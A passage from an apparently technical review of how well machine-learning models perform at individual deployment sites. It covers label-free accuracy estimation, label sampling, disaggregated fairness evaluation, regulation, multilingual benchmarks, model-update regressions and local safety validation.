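The last three rows cover subgroups for which a shortcut fails. In CelebA's training photographs, most blond people are women, so models learn to link the two and confidently label blond men as not blond. The more a model relies on this link, the more confident and the less accurate it can be on blond men. Two of the ten methods had correlations between −0.79 and −0.96 on these subgroups, but the comparison is partly unfair to them because they assume that the mix of classes hardly changes. Each of these test sets contains only one class, so the two methods give the lowest accuracy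 estimate to a model that gets everything right.

Yu and colleagues separately scored each category of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to check whether having only one class caused the failures. Five methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 across the categories. The researchers conclude that shortcuts play a key role in the failures. This matters for deployment because sites where a shortcut fails are the ones users most need to find.

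### Ranking sites for one model

*ODP-Bench* compares models on one dataset, whereas someone who already has a model needs to know at which sites it will fail. Rammouz and colleagues tested this with offensive-language classifiers in 15 American cities and review classifiers in 15 Amazon product categories. They averaged the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy over the different training sites:

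| Error predictor | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa, trained on errors | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Linear model, trained on errors | 0.13 | 0.35 |

The best predictor for cities was useless for product categories, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Part of the difference is that true accuracy varied less across product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points compared with 2.8 across cities, and small errors can easily change the ranking of nearly equal sites. With about 3,000 reviews per category, sampling noise in the measured accuracies, which no predictor can anticipate, could account for as much as 0.8 of those 1.5 points. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps between sites, the correlations rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

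This is encouraging for users who only want to find very bad sites. However, results were best when the artificial errors fell on examples already predicted to be misclassified, so a site that fails for a new reason would be harder to find.

For wildlife cameras, Jeon and colleagues tried the simplest method, comparing BioCLIP 2's average confidence at each of the 546 cameras with its accuracy there. The correlation was only moderate and many cameras did not fit the pattern, so they consider confidence too unreliable for deciding whether the untuned model is good enough for a new camera. Some of the correlation may come from the length of the list of possible species rather than from the photographs, because a short list raises both confidence and accuracy.

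### How far off the estimates are

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues measured the error of the estimates themselves. They trained a skin lesion classifier on one dataset and estimated its accuracy on seven others from different institutions. They also trained a classifier on everyday photographs and tested it on 95 kinds of artificial damage. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| | Damaged everyday photographs | Skin lesions, seven other datasets |
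|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| DoC | 11.7 | 15.3 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| MOVAL | 2.8 | 3.9 |

MOVAL's average error of 3.9 points on skin lesions is good, but the errors had a standard deviation of 3.8 points across the seven datasets. At least one estimate must therefore have been off by about 7 points or more.

The average hides much more in another test, where the models outline the prostate or a brain lesion in three-dimensional scans. The score is F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's on a scale from 0 to 100:

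| Average error of the F1 estimate | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, artificially altered scans | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, five other sources | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, artificially altered scans | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, 12 other scanners | 40.5 | 25.5 |
| Mean of the four tests | 16.1 | 7.7 |

Overall, MOVAL cuts the estimation error by more than half, to 7.7 points. But for a hospital with one of the 12 unfamiliar scanners, the error is 25.5 points, which is too large for the estimate to guide a decision. Tests on artificially altered scans did not reveal this problem, since the error on them was only 2.1 points.

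An unusual mix of classes causes a similar problem. When the everyday photographs came only from the two classes that were rarest in training, separate corrections for each class reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A camera that mostly photographs rare species could have the same problem.

FRAP's average error over 18 datasets was 6.5 points with CLIP as the outside model, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method. It was the most accurate method on only six of the 18. Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model, SigLIP, raised FRAP's average error to 7.3 points, an increase larger than its lead over the next-best method.

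### What a few hundred labels buy

The alternative is to label a random sample of the site's images. For a margin of error m with 95% confidence, the number of independent labels needed is about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/m².

At 80% accuracy, a margin of 10 points requires 62 labels, 5 points requires 246, and 3 points requires 683. If an ecologist needs half a minute per photograph, 246 labels take about two hours. The photographs should come from different bursts, because labelling whole bursts of ten could require about 1,350 labels for the 5-point margin.

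A label-free method can also be judged by how many labels would give the same average error. At 80% accuracy, an estimate from n random labels has an average error of about 32/√n points. MOVAL's average error on the skin lesions, 3.9 points, therefore corresponds to 67 labels, ATC's 8.3 points to 15, and FRAP's 6.5 points to 24. Labelling also gives a margin of error that holds at any site, including one where a shortcut fails, provided that the sample is random and the labels are correct.

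Even fewer labels can detect a collapse in accuracy. If a user labels 30 independent images and raises an alarm when the model gets 20 or fewer right, a model with 80% accuracy would trigger a false alarm 6% of the time, and a model with 50% accuracy would go undetected only 2% of the time. Checking all 546 StreamTrap cameras this way would take about 16,000 labels, compared with 134,000 to estimate accuracy at every camera with a 5-point margin of error.

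Measuring accuracy takes many more labels when the important cases are rare. If a sepsis model's sensitivity is around 80%, a hospital needs 246 patients with sepsis to measure it to within 5 percentage points. At a sepsis rate of 4%, the hospital would have to check about 6,150 randomly chosen patients to find that many.

### Combining labels with predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a few labels to correct an estimate based on many unlabelled images. Let qᵢ be a label-free guess at whether the model is right about image i, such as its confidence, and let cᵢ be 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is

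accuracy ≈ (mean of q over all unlabelled images) + (mean of c − q over the labelled images).

The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second term measures the bias and removes it. Suppose a model's average confidence is 92% on 10,000 unlabelled photographs from a new camera. An ecologist labels 100 others, chosen at random. The model gets 80 of them right, with an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence on these is 11 points too high, so the estimate is 92 − 11 = 81%. This is higher than 80% because the model was a little less confident on the labelled photographs than on the rest, which suggests they were slightly harder than average.

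The number of labels saved depends on how well the guesses separate right answers from wrong ones. If the correlation between q and c is r and there are many unlabelled images, the method needs about (1 − r²) times as many labels as ordinary sampling. This holds when the user multiplies q in both terms by a suitable constant, which can be estimated from the labelled images. For a 5-point margin at 80% accuracy, the number of labels falls from 246 to 224 if r is 0.3, to 185 if r is 0.5, and to 89 if r is 0.8.

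At a site where a shortcut fails, the model's confidence may barely correlate with whether it is right. The constant then shrinks towards zero, and the estimate approaches the ordinary one from the labelled images. The user no longer gets by with fewer labels, but avoids the falsely high estimate that confidence or agreement alone could give.

The method fails if the labelled images are not a random sample of the site's images. If staff label only the clear photographs, for example, the correction will be too small. The sample also has to be recent, because conditions at a site change.

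Label-free estimates can help an organisation with many sites decide which to label first. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend a manual check when estimated performance is too low, when different confidence scores disagree strongly, or when the predicted mix of classes is far from the mix in the in-distribution data. Sites with none of these warning signs still need some labels, because a model can be confidently wrong without showing any of them.

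## Reporting by group: what algorithmic fairness established

Labelled results from many sites help other users only if the testers publish them separately for each site. Fairness researchers have long argued the same about groups of people, and they call reporting performance separately for each group *disaggregated evaluation*. Medicine had similar rules earlier. Barocas, Guo and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trials to report results by race, gender and age. The best-known example in AI is a 2018 study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

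### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They assigned gender from names, titles and appearance, using two categories because the classifiers did.

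| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| South Africa: darker-skinned women | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| South Africa: worst of the other three groups | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

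(The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but the Microsoft and IBM totals add up only if each rate is the share of the group that the product misclassified.)

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A breakdown by gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 34.7% for darker-skinned women. That group included about 270 women, so the standard error is at most three points and chance cannot explain the gap.

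The overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. If IBM's error rate within each group stayed the same but the test had IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

The country rows help separate the effect of skin type from that of image quality, which can also distort comparisons between sites. Nearly all the darker-skinned people came from African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so poor photographs could have looked like an effect of skin type. But the gap was just as large in South Africa, where the portraits were sharp and evenly lit and included people with lighter and darker skin. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but the upper end of a 95% interval for zero errors out of 27 is 13%, which is below all three error rates for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini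 and Gebru do not conclude that skin colour itself causes the errors, because it may be associated with facial shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

### What happened after publication

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) investigated how publicly naming the companies had affected their products. According to Barocas and colleagues, this follow-up found that the companies had addressed the disparities. This is encouraging evidence that publishing results by group can improve products, though it is less informative about groups that the published breakdown left out. Barocas and colleagues note that newer face datasets represent some groups better but still contain few people from rare groups.

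In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a much larger test of face recognition software, which decides whether photographs show the same person. The test covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. Their training data may explain this, though NIST did not investigate causes.

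NIST has continued the tests, and its *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's lowest and highest false-match rates among 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex.

These rates can change when the same algorithm searches a different database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example from searches of a database of border photographs. False matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women, and 19 times as common for West African women. But the database contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, and each additional person is another chance of a false match. If false matches occur mostly within a group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for size changes the ratios from 200 and 19 to about 60 and 50. The algorithm would then be similarly bad at telling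 East Asian women apart and at telling West African women apart, and most of the difference between their false match rates would come from how many of each the database contains.

### Model cards and the choices behind a breakdown

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed publishing such results in a model card, a short standard document that records a model's intended use, data, performance and limitations. It breaks performance down by demographic group, by conditions relevant to the task, and by combinations of these. The conditions could include the hospital or the type of camera, so the format already allows results by site. The developer still decides which groups and conditions to include.

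Barocas and colleagues examine this and other choices, starting with who does the testing. Developers understand the parts of their system and can test it before release, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders are more credible and may think of groups the developers overlooked, but they often can't see inside the system and have to judge it by its outputs.

Testers then have to choose between social categories, such as race, and visible properties, such as skin tone. Results by race are more directly relevant to discrimination, but racial categories differ between countries, and someone has to decide who belongs to each. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type partly for this reason. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for combinations of properties as well as single ones. Each combination includes fewer people, so the estimation methods for small groups described earlier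 are useful here.

A gap between groups can also come from something other than the property that defines them. NIST's 2019 test found more missed matches for Asian faces, possibly because the time between the two photographs differed by group. Testers can hold such factors constant, but doing so can hide a failure. Poor lighting reduces face detection more for darker-skinned people, so a test in good light would miss the problem. Testing under many conditions is more conclusive but takes more data. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, meaning they can reveal a possible problem but not establish its cause.

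The choice of data involves similar compromises:

- Existing datasets are cheap but may contain few people from the groups of interest.
- Photographs from the web can fill some gaps, usually without the consent of the people in them.
- Records from the system's actual use reflect real conditions but may not say who belongs to which group.
- New data can be designed for the purpose, at much greater cost.

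The data must also include cases that fail at an earlier step. If testers use only photographs in which software has already found a face, they will miss people whose faces it fails to find. The StreamTrap results for wildlife cameras have the same limitation, because they cover only photographs with a confidently detected animal.

Finally, testers have to choose a metric. If face recognition controls the entrance to an office, a false negative shuts out an employee and a false positive lets in a stranger, so a single error rate would combine two different harms. The choice between reporting a difference and reporting a ratio matters too. False-negative rates of 1% and 10% differ by only nine percentage points, but people in the second group are ten times as likely to be shut out.

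### When unequal results are not a sign of bias

A performance gap between groups, or the lack of one, does not prove whether a model is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ, for example in how common a disease is.

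Suppose that 20% of people in group A and 5% of people in group B have a disease. The model's scores for ill people have the same distribution in both groups, and so do its scores for healthy people. The table compares three ways of setting the alarm threshold in group B, assuming the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for ill and healthy people.

| | Group A | Group B, same score | Group B, same risk | Group B, equally reliable alarms |
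|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found (sensitivity) | 90% | 90% | 71% | 58% |
| Healthy people cleared (specificity) | 80% | 80% | 94% | 97% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 53% | 19% | 39% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80.5% | 93% | 95% |

With the same score threshold, the model recognises ill and healthy people equally well in both groups. An alarm is more likely to be false in group B only because a smaller share of that group is ill.

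In the next column, the model takes each group's disease rate into account and raises an alarm for anyone with at least a 13.5% risk. People with the same risk now get the same decision, but the model finds a smaller share of the ill people in group B. In the last column, alarms are equally reliable in both groups, but achieving this means missing 21 of every 50 ill people in group B, compared with five at the original threshold. Accuracy is highest in this column, even though the model misses more ill people than in any other.

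Equal accuracy can also hide a failure in one group. If the model found only 50% of the ill people in group B and cleared 84% of the healthy ones, its accuracy would be 82% in both groups.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a *controlled evaluation*, which reweights the data to make the groups comparable, much like the matched validation of the heart-valve model. If we reweight group A so that 5% of its members are ill and keep the same score threshold, its accuracy becomes 80.5%, equal to group B's. The difference in disease rates therefore explains the whole gap.

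Such a comparison can also hide a failure. Suppose a model performs poorly for older patients because its training data included few of them, and one group has more older patients than another. Matching the groups by age would remove the gap between them without making the model better for older patients. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend controlled evaluation alongside the ordinary results by group.

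They tried the method on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between groups for predicting income than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Such gaps can therefore have different explanations in different tasks.

Neither type of evaluation can reveal every bias in the data. If doctors often miss a disease in one group, the labels will record many ill people as healthy, and a model that misses the same people will look accurate.

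### From groups to sites

Most of these lessons also apply to sites. Differences in disease rates can explain gaps between hospitals, as they did for the sepsis alarms at MetroHealth. Results for combinations of site and other factors matter because a model may fail only on portable X-rays at one hospital. Choosing the sites before seeing the results prevents a developer from leaving out those where the model did badly.

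Sites are harder to report on than the groups in a fairness evaluation, which are usually few and exist before release. A wildlife model may run on thousands of cameras, and people will install more after its developers publish their results. A report can't list those future sites, so it should describe the conditions at the tested ones, such as the type of scanner or the share of night photographs. New users can then look for a tested site similar to their own, but they still need to test the model on their own data.

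A poor result for one site is often easier to act on than a poor result for one group, because someone at the site often decides whether and how to use the model. A hospital can set its own alarm threshold, retrain the model or decline to use it. Face recognition systems generally use one threshold for everyone because, as NIST explains, they usually can't adjust it according to who is in the photograph. Using a different threshold for each race would also raise legal and ethical objections that don't arise when two hospitals set different thresholds.

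Reporting by site also raises a different confidentiality concern. The sensitive information may be the site's identity, whereas in reporting by group it is usually which group a person belongs to. A hospital may not want competitors to see its results, and a camera's location could help poachers find rare animals. Codes such as "Hospital 4" solve part of the problem if each site is told its own code. But readers of a public report also need enough detail to judge whether Hospital 4 resembles their own hospital, and that detail may reveal which hospital it is.

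Sites and groups can overlap. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, regulators noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Reporting results by store could have revealed the problem even without records of customers' race.

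### What rules and standards ask for

The FDA makes the most direct request for results by site in its proposed guidance for AI-enabled medical devices. Under the draft, a device's labelling should explain performance across important subgroups, and analysis by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment is generally appropriate. The FDA also asks manufacturers to give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, describe the study sites and sample size, and report subgroup results at each alarm threshold where applicable, but a model card is optional.

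None of this is binding, because the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is still a draft, marked "not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The process for generative AI devices is at an earlier stage, since the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper and asked for comments only in August.

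The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires providers of high-risk systems to document expected overall accuracy and accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. Their instructions to users must include performance for these groups "when appropriate". The Act also requires data that suit the geographical setting where the system will operate, but it does not explicitly require a separate accuracy figure for each hospital or region. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed later dates.

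Researchers who publish clinical prediction models have a separate standard, TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024. Authors who follow it should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also say whether and how they measured differences between clusters such as hospitals or countries, and report those differences if they examined them. A study can therefore complete the checklist without giving a result for any single hospital. The guideline is not legally binding, so its force depends on the journals that ask authors to follow it.

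### A minimal report for each site

A useful report need not be long. This invented example covers three versions of a model at four hospitals, with independent images and 95% intervals:

| | Images | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Change from version 1 to 3, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 900 | 78% | 84% | 88% (86 to 90) | +10 (8 to 12) |
| Hospital 2 | 400 | 62% | 70% | 76% (72 to 80) | +14 (10 to 18) |
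| Hospital 3 | 400 | 82% | 80% | 74% (70 to 78) | −8 (−12 to −4) |
| Hospital 4 | 40 | 85% | 80% | 90% (76 to 97) | +5 (−7 to 17) |
| All images | 1,740 | 75% | 80% | 82% | +7 |

Pooled accuracy rises with each version, but Hospital 3 would have been better off keeping version 1. Hospital 2 has gained the most accuracy but is still well below Hospital 1. Hospital 4 has too few images to show whether the update helped.

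All three versions were tested on the same images, and the intervals for the change assume that exactly one of versions 1 and 3 is right on 14% to 20% of them. If some images came from the same burst or patient, the report should also give the number of bursts or patients and widen the intervals. With many more models, a plot with a line for each hospital could replace the last column.

Notes to the table should state when and how each hospital collected its images, who labelled them and by what definition, which cases the testers excluded, and which alarm threshold each hospital used. For a medical model, sensitivity and specificity should have their own columns, with the numbers of ill and healthy patients, because accuracy alone could hide a failure like the one in group B. The report should also name or count the sites that use the model but have not tested it, so that readers do not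 mistake the tested sites for all the sites that use it.

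## Whether more capable models are safer at every site

When a new version of a model comes out, most sites have no table like the one above and know only that it scores higher overall. Each site needs to know how likely the new version is to be better there, and whether it will be good enough to use.

### Better and good enough

If the gains at different sites follow a normal distribution, the share of sites that improve is

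Φ(mean gain / standard deviation of the gains).

Suppose the gains across sites have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With a mean gain of 3 points, about 95% of sites improve, but with a mean gain of 1 point, only 71% do. A large mean gain is therefore good evidence that an untested site will improve, while a small one is weak evidence.

Accuracy at a site can improve and still be too low for its users. Suppose accuracy at 200 sites averages 84%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and users need at least 80%. About 42 sites are below that. If a new version raises the average to 87.5% without changing the spread, about 13 sites are still below 80%, even though most of them may have improved.

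One reason to expect more capable models to be safer at every site is that large gains usually come from skills that help everywhere, such as recognising an animal from an unusual angle. Broad pretraining can also replace a shortcut with something better, which may be why the reversed trends reported by Salaudeen and colleagues disappeared among vision-language models.

However, the gains may go mostly to sites where models already did well, and results at some sites may get worse. BioCLIP 2 beat the older CLIP on average but still did poorly at many cameras, and large pathology models still encode which medical centre an image came from. Success at one site also does not make up for errors at another, because a patient whose tumour the model misses does not benefit from its better results at a different hospital.

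### Model size and gaps between groups

In 2023, Richards and colleagues found large regional gaps in accuracy in the best models. On DollarStreet, the gap between the best and worst regions averaged 14.5 points for ResNets, an older type of network, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Increasing the size of the model or training set did not narrow the gaps, but the error bars were too wide to establish that it made them worse.

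Better-chosen data narrowed the regional gap more. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one model on DollarStreet's own training images, its accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On the probit scale, the gap fell from about 0.57 to 0.18, assuming the two regions lie equally far above and below the average. On GeoDE, which the retraining did not use, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

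Experiments on model size alone have had mixed but not alarming results. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), larger models did not do worse on the worst group. Among pretrained models, worst-group accuracy rose with size for bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it hardly changed for photographs of faces. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares four sizes of ResNet on seven datasets. Overall scores tended to rise slightly with size, but the worst-off group did not consistently gain.

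Whether a gap widens can depend on the score. Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *DivShift*, trained plant classifiers on photographs by casual users of a nature app and tested them on photographs by its most active users:

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, casual users | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Pooled accuracy, active users | 48.4% | 55.9% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 23.1 points |
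| Macro-average over species, casual users | 35.2% | 47.4% |
| Macro-average over species, active users | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Gap | 14.1 points | 21.0 points |

The vision transformer scores higher for both groups on both measures. The gap between the groups is almost constant in pooled accuracy but much wider in the macro-average, so the transformer's gains on less common species were mostly on the familiar kind of photograph.

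A system can also improve without fixing many of the cases that its rivals get wrong too. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, followed commercial systems for recognising speech commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. Some of this shortfall is unsurprising, because a case that three systems get wrong is probably hard or mislabelled. Still, switching supplier or waiting for an update may not help a user whom all three systems fail.

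### Frontier language models, language by language

The vision results above are mostly for models that are small or old by current standards. Researchers have since tested much stronger language models in many languages, and this section treats each language as a site.

The most encouraging trend comes from Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*. They had 53 models translate English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. From the oldest models to the newest, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text online, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for those with the most. Burkert and colleagues note that the second group had little room to improve. That does not seem to explain the whole difference, because on the probit scale the gains are still about 0.46 and 0.12. (The scores are not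 shares of correct answers, so this is only a rough check.)

Average scores over all models still differ widely between languages, at 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Translation was better in languages that make up more of the web, with a correlation of 0.86 between the score and the logarithm of a language's share.

Models that perform similarly in well-resourced languages can differ greatly in other languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) translates texts through chains of several languages. Several models did well on chains of widely used languages, but Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7 on African and South American chains.

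*HealMed* (2026) finds the same pattern in medicine. It tests 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, using translations that medical experts checked. The five proprietary models were the most accurate overall and had the smallest accuracy gaps, 1.9 to 5.5 points, between six well-resourced languages and the other three (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). This supports the view that the most capable models also perform the most evenly.

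Among the weaker models, overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy in the less-resourced languages. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B scored 65.0% and 65.3% overall, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points, which implies scores of about 47% and 59% in the three less-resourced languages. Grouping those languages also hides differences among them. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 6 points lower in Thai than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

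Among top models, the best one overall may not be the best locally. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on exam questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average, 79.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 77.5%. In 36 languages, at least one other model beat Gemini, but only eight of those differences were statistically significant, and a few of the eight could be due to chance because so many languages were compared. Rankings in individual languages mostly resembled the overall one. We should expect many local exceptions when the overall lead is only about two points.

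Romanou and colleagues also identified questions about regional facts that the models as a group answered no better than by guessing, whether asked in the original language or in English. These made up 13.6% of the regional-fact questions overall but more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Choosing the top model would do little to help a user who needs those facts. Larger open models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that size narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

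A gap between languages that has closed on one test may still exist on a harder one. In *XLGoBench* (2026), models reached almost 100% in every language on simple algorithmic tasks, and gaps appeared only when the tasks became more complex. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), a test of basic linguistic ability, the best models scored almost 99% in the best-resourced languages, but all models scored between 60% and 69% in the least-resourced ones, where guessing gives 50%.

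### New versions that break old answers

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version of a model gets right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way, while some later studies divide by the number the old version got right. If the old version got 80 of 100 cases right and four of those flip, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 5% by the second.

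Negative flips are common even when a new version is clearly better. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates of small open language models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The old versions solved 43 to 125 of the programming problems in one test, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60% in some settings, with more flips when the overall gain was small. Many of these flips were in summarisation, partly because even a slight fall in a summary's score counts as a flip. According to *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), even very small changes in training can cause flips.

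Flips alone do not mean that a site has got worse, since Zhong and colleagues found that even copies of one model trained with different random seeds disagree on some examples. A site's change in accuracy is the share of cases the new version fixes minus the share it breaks. If the new version fixes 8% of cases and breaks 4% at every site, every site gains four points. If the broken cases cluster, and the new version fixes 5% and breaks 11% at one site, that site loses six points.

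It is hard to predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs, such as the new version's confidence and how much its output probabilities had shifted, and found that none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version, which gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss. That gain was 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. Sending requests back also loses any fixes the new version made among them.

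### A new version at 200 sites

Suppose a company runs a model at 200 sites of equal size, and a new version raises accuracy by four percentage points at 190 of them and lowers it by six at the other ten. The average gain is (190 × 4 − 10 × 6)/200 = 3.5 points. Someone who sees only that average can't tell that ten sites lost accuracy, or which ones.

The company could test both versions on the same labelled images at each site and install the new one only where it gets more right. The table assumes that the images are independent and that exactly one version is right on 16% of them.

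| | Install everywhere | Test on 100 images per site | Test on 300 images per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining sites that get the new version | 10 | 0.5 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| Improving sites that keep the old version | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Average gain over all sites | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Labels needed | 0 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

The smaller test prevents almost all the losses, but so many improving sites fail it by chance that the average gain is lower than with no test. The company might reasonably install the new version everywhere and deal with complaints if the model sorts holiday photographs, but if it reads X-rays, the ten hospitals have a strong claim to a test, even one that lowers the average gain. The larger test does better on both losses and average gain, but takes about 500 hours of labelling at half a minute per image. The company can reuse the labels for the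 next version as long as conditions at the sites have not changed.

Small risks also add up over repeated updates. If each update independently has a 5% chance of not helping a given site, then after five updates, about 45 of the 200 sites will have had at least one that didn't help.

### What a safety case for one site needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The pooled trend can support one by helping to identify the most promising model, but the rest of the evidence has to come from the site.

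The site should decide what accuracy is acceptable before it sees any results. The acceptable level depends on the harm an error does and on what would happen without the model. A hospital with no radiologist at night might accept a model that a hospital with three radiologists would reject. For a medical model, the site should set separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity, and include any patient group for which the model could plausibly be less accurate.

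The site should then test the model locally and require a score high enough that a pass is unlikely to be luck. Suppose the requirement is 80% accuracy and the site labels 300 independent images. For the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 80%, the model has to get about 85% of them right. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would pass about 95% of the time, and one with 82% only about 10%. A site that can't collect enough labels for this test should treat the model's output as a suggestion for someone to check.

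Because conditions change, the site also needs to monitor the model and have a rule for withdrawing it. For example, it could label 50 random cases a month and suspend the model if 12 or more are wrong. If the model's true accuracy stayed at 88%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 15% of years. If accuracy fell to 70%, there would be an 86% chance of suspending the model in the first month. The site should also retest the model as soon as the scanner, the model version or the patients change, rather than wait for the monthly count.

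The rule should specify who can suspend the model and what replaces it. If the replacement is the previous version, someone has to keep that version running, and it must still meet the requirement. Agreeing on this in advance matters because staff who rely on a model may be reluctant to turn it off.

### Recurring local validation in medicine

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose much of this for hospitals in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals that did not help develop it. Youssef and colleagues argue that a model's passing such a test at a few hospitals is too little evidence of how it will perform at the next one, especially when its inputs reflect how a hospital works as well as how ill its patients are. If a model for predicting readmissions worked equally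 well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible.

Under their proposal, each hospital would:

1. test the model on its own past records;
2. run it in *silent mode*, where the model scores current patients but its output does not influence their care, and compare the scores with what happens to them;
3. fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period;
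4. repeat the tests after the model goes into use.

Other researchers agree with the premise. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that performance will differ between places because patients and measurements do, and that both also change over time. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, present an international collaboration that promotes local evaluation.

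The main objection to local testing is its cost, which Youssef and colleagues don't estimate. As calculated earlier, a hospital may have to check thousands of patients to measure a sepsis model's sensitivity precisely. A large hospital might do this every year, but a small one may not see enough sepsis cases in a year. If only rich hospitals can afford the tests, patients at other hospitals will have either a model that hasn't been tested there or no model.

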